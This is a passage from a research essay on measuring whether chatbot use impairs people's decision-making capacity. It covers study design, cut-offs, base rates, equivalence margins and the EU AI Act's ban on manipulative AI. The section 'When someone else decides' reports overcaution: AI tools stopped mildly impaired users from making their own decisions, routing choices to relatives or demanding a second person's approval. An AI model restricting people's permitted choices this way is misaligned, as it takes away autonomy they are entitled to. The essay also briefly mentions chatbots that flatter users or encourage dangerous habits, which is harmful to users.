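This is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo their users. It doesn't prove that chatbots cause delusions, because something outside the chat could affect the timing of the messages. A manic episode that builds up over a sleepless night, for example, could make the user's messages steadily more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. An experiment could separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues rightly consider it unethical to induce delusions. They also point out that their labels describe what a message contains, not what its writer believes.

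Even a perfect account of who influenced whom would lack a baseline, because nobody tested these users' abilities before they started chatting or compared them with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

### When someone else decides

A log also may not show who made a decision. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI tools such as medical question-answering assistants and memory-training apps. They interviewed 31 of the users, and a doctor or relative of the 14 whose impairment was too severe for an interview.

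The tools often passed decisions to other people. A 70-year-old man with mild impairment said a system had told him not to decide by himself and to show its advice to his daughter. He gave her his phone and, he said, "after she read it, she told me what to do". A 60-year-old man wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required face recognition from a second person.

These men had lost a chance to use their abilities, though the abilities themselves hadn't necessarily weakened. Apparently no one had checked whether they could make those particular decisions. Such safeguards may be reasonable for people with severe impairment, but nearly all the participants with mild impairment experienced some conflict between being protected and being free to choose. Other tools helped people think for themselves. For example, a man who had lost his medicine gradually remembered where it was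 after a question from one tool about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before.

Meng and colleagues warn that conflicts over autonomy become harder to see as impairment worsens, because people are less able to notice restrictions or object to them. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that users are content. The study had no comparison group and did not score anyone's decision-making abilities, so it can't show whether the tools changed those abilities.

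### Interviewing people whose chats are on record

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users in future research. Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of their 19 participants supported what was in the logs. A further step would be to give the adapted capacity interview to a sample of the users whose chats were logged.

Volunteers would agree to share their chats and to let researchers contact them. They would take the loan interview when they joined, as a baseline. A model would then rate their conversations as they happened. Within two days of a conversation rated as severe, the researchers would invite that volunteer to a second interview. They would also invite another volunteer whose conversation was similar in length and topic but rated low.

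An interviewer who didn't know the ratings would ask each person about a new pair of loans, then about the real decision they had discussed in the chat and what they had done since. Other raters would try to predict the interview scores from the chat alone. If the raters couldn't, researchers would have good reason not to infer capacity from logs.

At the rates Sharma and colleagues found, researchers would need about 30,000 conversations to find 100 with severe vulnerability, and about 130,000 to find 100 with severe reality distortion potential. A thousand volunteers who each had ten conversations a week would produce 30,000 conversations in three weeks and 130,000 in 13.

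If people with severe ratings had scored lower from the start, the chats might have contributed little to their low scores. A larger fall in their scores than in the comparison group's would be better evidence of harm, although a bad week could cause both a worrying chat and a poor interview.

The people most affected may refuse the second interview. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking volunteers at the start for permission to contact a relative. They should also report how those who refused differed from those who took part. Because many ratings will be wrong, the invitation shouldn't imply that the person is ill. If a conversation shows signs of immediate danger, a clinician should offer help before the interview.

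## Deciding whether a measured difference amounts to impairment

Suppose that in the payment-plan trial, people who used the ordinary assistant score 0.3 standard deviations lower on appreciation than people who read the page of facts, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This is impairment by the definition used so far, because a conversation lowered one ability, for a stated decision, relative to a stated comparison.

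If the standard deviation is one point, the average chatbot user lost 0.3 of a point out of 4. A randomly chosen chatbot user would score lower than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Nearly everyone in both groups would probably still pass a clinical assessment, so it would be wrong to say that chatbots leave people unable to decide. To claim more than a fall in scores, a researcher has to set a cut-off for the range where low scores matter and show how many people dropped below it.

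### A small shift at the edge

Suppose 5% of the readers score below some cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations below the readers' average. If everyone's score fell by 0.3 standard deviations, the cut-off would be only 1.345 standard deviations below the new average, and about 9% of people would score below it. Among 100,000 people making the decision, that is roughly 3,900 more people below the cut-off.

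| Fall in everyone's score | Below a cut-off that 5% missed before | Below a cut-off that 1% missed before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 SD | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 SD | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 SD | 12.6% | 3.4% |

These figures assume that everyone loses the same amount, which is unlikely. The same average fall of 0.3 standard deviations could come from a random tenth of users losing three standard deviations each, which would put about 14% below the cut-off instead of 9%. It could also come from the higher-scoring half losing 0.6 each while the rest lose nothing. The share below the cut-off would then stay at 5%, because everyone who lost points would still score above it.

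Researchers should therefore count the people below the cut-off in each group instead of estimating the number from the averages. This takes a bigger trial, because detecting a rise from 5% to 9% with 80% power requires about 650 people per group, while detecting the 0.3 difference in averages requires only 175. With 308 people per group, the payment-plan trial could report the count but would often miss a rise of that size.

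### Why a low score should not label anyone

If impairment is rare, telling each user who falls below the same cut-off that a chatbot has impaired them could be wrong in most cases. Suppose that 1% of users are impaired, and that the test flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of 10,000 users, 100 are impaired and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are not impaired. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged users, about 7%, are impaired.

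The same test would do much better on a hospital ward, because more of the people there lack capacity. The shares below for patients come from the clinical review by Barstow and colleagues.

| People tested | Share who are impaired | Share of flagged people who are impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users (invented) | 1% | 7% |
| Medical inpatients | 26% | 74% |
| People with Alzheimer's disease | 54% | 90% |

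Raising the specificity to 99% would help a lot, but more than half of the flagged chatbot users would still be unimpaired. Without a criterion standard, nobody could establish the test's sensitivity or specificity in chatbot users. A single low score also doesn't show that someone has changed, since a person's score has to change a lot before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing groups is less demanding. If 1% of readers and 2% of chatbot users are impaired, the test flags 10.7% of the readers and 11.4% of the chatbot users. The measured gap is 0.7 percentage points instead of the true 1, but the group with more impairment still has the higher rate, provided that the test makes errors at the same rate in both groups.

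### Where a cut-off could come from

Clinicians need a yes-or-no answer about a patient's capacity because someone must have the final say over treatment. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on capacity observes that nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. Researchers who compare averages need a cut-off only to describe what happened to the people with the lowest scores.

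One way to set the cut-off is to ask experts. Exam boards often use the Angoff method, in which each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates how that candidate would do on every question. In the loan interview, debt advisers could imagine a borrower who is barely able to choose between the loans. If they expect this borrower to average 1.6 points on what the loans cost, 1.4 on what happens after a late payment and 0.6 on the question about month four, the cut-off for understanding would be 3.6 out of 6. Ben, with 3, would fall below it, and Ana, with 6, would be well above it.

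Experts may expect too much because they find the material easy. According to the encyclopedia entry, any acceptable account of capacity must imply that most ordinary adults have it most of the time, and this can serve as a check. If 40% of leaflet readers score below the advisers' cut-off, the advisers have described a good borrower rather than a barely capable one.

Researchers can also base the cut-off on the control group, for example by setting it at the score that 95% of readers reach. This needs no experts, and the result is easy to state, such as "9% of chatbot users scored below the level that 95% of readers reached." But it makes 5% of readers "impaired" by definition, however well they decide. If the leaflet is so bad that hardly anyone understands it, the cut-off will be very low and the chatbot will look harmless. If scores are in whole points, there may also be no score that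 exactly 5% of readers fall below. With 308 readers, the cut-off would depend on the lowest 15 or so, and the researcher should ideally set it in a separate pilot.

Experts judge what the decision requires, while the control group's scores show how well people usually do. Researchers who have to choose one method should probably use the control group's scores, which involve less guesswork, and describe the result as unusually low performance instead of incapacity.

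### Whether the standard should rise with risk

The stakes of the decision could also set the cut-off. Clinicians who use a sliding scale already require more ability for a dangerous choice than for a trivial one. Some philosophers go further and apply different standards to the two possible answers to one question. Suppose a patient will die without a treatment that carries little risk. Mistakenly refusing it would harm her far more than mistakenly accepting it, so they argue that refusing should require more ability. By this reasoning, the man with the tablets might, with the same scores, be competent to stay on his anticoagulant but not to stop it.

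Culver and Gert object that one point of finding a patient competent is to let him make whatever decision he wants about the treatment. It is also odd to think that the man could lose his capacity just by changing his mind.

Defenders reply that a society that valued only free choice would have no reason to assess capacity and would honour any choice a patient could express. Because society also values patients' welfare, every threshold is already a compromise between the two. They see no reason to use the same threshold for both answers when one puts the patient in much more danger than the other.

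This is a decent argument about when a clinician should step in, but in an experiment, a stricter standard for the riskier option can make equally able groups appear to differ in impairment. Suppose the researchers set a cut-off for the Flat payment plan that 5% of each group would miss, and a stricter one for the riskier Streak plan that 15% would miss. If 30% of readers and 60% of chatbot users choose the Streak plan, and ability has no bearing on the choice, then 8% of readers and 11% of chatbot users count as impaired. The two groups have identical scores, so the difference comes entirely from what they chose, which a capacity measure is supposed to ignore.

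Researchers should therefore use the same cut-off for every option within a decision. They can set a higher cut-off for a decision about an anticoagulant than for one about payment plans, as long as they choose both before seeing the scores.

### What a null result needs

A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless, because the trial may have been too small to detect the harm. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a fall larger than the margin and the other ruling out a rise larger than the margin.

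Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In the payment-plan trial, the 90% interval would extend about 0.12 on each side of the observed difference.

| Observed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.12 to +0.12 | No difference large enough to matter |
| −0.10 | −0.22 to +0.02 | Inconclusive |
| −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.03 | Scores fell, but perhaps too little to matter |
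| −0.35 | −0.47 to −0.23 | Scores fell by more than the margin |

A difference of −0.10 is the result people are most likely to misreport. It isn't statistically significant, so a company could announce that its chatbot had no effect, even though the data are compatible with a fall larger than the margin.

Researchers have to publish the equivalence margin before the trial starts, since anyone who has seen the results can pick one wide enough to contain them. The shift calculation helps them choose it. If scores fell by 0.2 standard deviations, about 24 more people in every 1,000 would score below a cut-off that 5% missed before. A fall of 0.1 would add about 11. Anyone who considers 24 too many needs the smaller margin, which requires a larger trial. Without baseline scores, an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference takes about 430 people per group for a margin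 of 0.2 and about 1,710 for a margin of 0.1. For a decision that millions of people make with a chatbot's help, the smaller margin seems worth the extra cost of the larger trial.

None of this rescues a null result if the pilot has already shown that the interview can't register a fall.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain AI systems that distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". Of the laws discussed here, it gives a regulator the most obvious use for a capacity study. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. They also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the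 EU AI Act* counts as a fifth condition.

| Condition | Could a capacity study help to prove it? |
|---|---|
| Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | No |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No, though transcripts of the conversations could |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have | Yes, for the impairment; the trial's record of choices bears on the rest |
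| The behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | No |
| A plausible causal link connects these | Partly, because random assignment ties the impairment to the conversation |

The European Commission's guidelines define appreciable impairment as a "substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions", beyond minor or negligible effects. They give no number, so nobody can say whether a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be enough. To make an informed decision, people must know and understand the relevant information, including their options and the risks and benefits of each. This is close to what capacity interviews score as understanding. But the definition of an informed decision also includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour, which no clinical instrument covers. A study meant for a regulator should therefore add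 a question such as "How might the assistant have influenced your choice?" Ben, who cited the AI twice and then said that the decision was entirely his own, would do badly on this question.

The standard of proof is lower than a scientist might expect, because the effects don't need to have happened yet. There must be sufficient indication that they are likely or that the system can cause them. This is judged from all the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and methods, and information about the system's real-life impact. A randomised trial and a study of chat logs could each supply some of this evidence.

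Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average person in the group it reaches, a test the guidelines borrow from EU consumer law. In consumer law, authorities use their own judgement about the typical reaction, with help from behavioural research. The test is explicitly not statistical, so nobody has to prove that a certain percentage of consumers were misled. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decision-making capacity. It has also held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, which would matter for a chatbot that flatters users but gets every fact right.

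The average-person test can miss the harm from a small shift, because a fall of 0.3 standard deviations barely affects the person in the middle of the distribution and does most of its damage at the low end. The guidelines do allow authorities to look at specific individuals where the average is a poor guide, for example when the manipulation is highly personalised or the harm falls on a vulnerable group. A regulator worried about people at the low end would probably have to rely on this exception.

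Proving that the system used a banned technique may be harder than proving impairment. Under the guidelines, the ban applies even if a system picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. But it doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot that makes up a fact by accident may also fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it isn't meant for or deployed in sensitive areas such as health. So if the man stopped his tablets because a general chatbot wrongly told him that they stop working after a year, the ban might well not apply. In one of the Commission's own examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack. That would fall under the ban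 even if the provider never intended it.

An ethical trial can't show significant harm, because its designers make sure that nobody suffers any. Losing a few pounds on a payment plan falls far below the threshold. For physical harm, the guidelines give bruises as an example of harm too minor to count, while a stroke would clearly be serious enough. A regulator would need evidence of harm from other sources, such as medical records or user reports.

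The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The ban has applied since February 2025, but member states have been slow to set up enforcement. They had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

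Lawmakers have since amended Article 5 but left its wording about informed decisions unchanged, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

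### Ordinary reliance and paternalism

Some people will object to measuring impairment at all, because everyone lets others do some of their thinking. Patients trust surgeons, and drivers follow a satnav through towns they couldn't find on a map. If researchers call similar reliance on a chatbot "impairment", they make an ordinary habit sound like a symptom, and someone will then want to protect users from it. That would be a poor use of the idea of capacity, which grew out of informed consent, a doctrine that developed in response to paternalism among doctors and researchers.

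The reply is that the finding concerns the system, not the user's rights. Participants keep the right to choose a payment plan, whatever they score. Similarly, when a trial shows that an antihistamine slows drivers' reactions, the manufacturer prints a warning on the packet, and people with hay fever keep their licences. Random assignment supports this reply. Participants were assigned at random to talk to the assistant or read the page, so a difference between the groups reflects what they were given, not what kind of people they are.

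This answer works well for averages, but the objection is valid for some uses of the scores. If scores fall only when people stop using their aids, the fall is more fairly called dependence, and someone who knowingly left the decision to the AI has delegated it.

The reply also fails if a company starts scoring its own customers. The company could run a version of the test on their chats and send anyone with a low score to a relative or a restricted mode. Some of the tools that Meng and colleagues studied already pass decisions to family members. With the error rates above, about 93 of every 100 people the company restricted would be unimpaired. Researchers can make such scoring less likely by publishing only group results, deleting individual scores when the study ends and stating that nobody has validated the interview for screening.

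Acting on the system can also be paternalistic. Users lose very little if a company is asked to make its chatbot flatter them less, but withdrawing the chatbot removes a source of help, and the loss would be greatest for people who have no pharmacist or adviser to turn to. A regulator who banned the chatbot because it did worse than a good leaflet could leave those people less able to decide than before.
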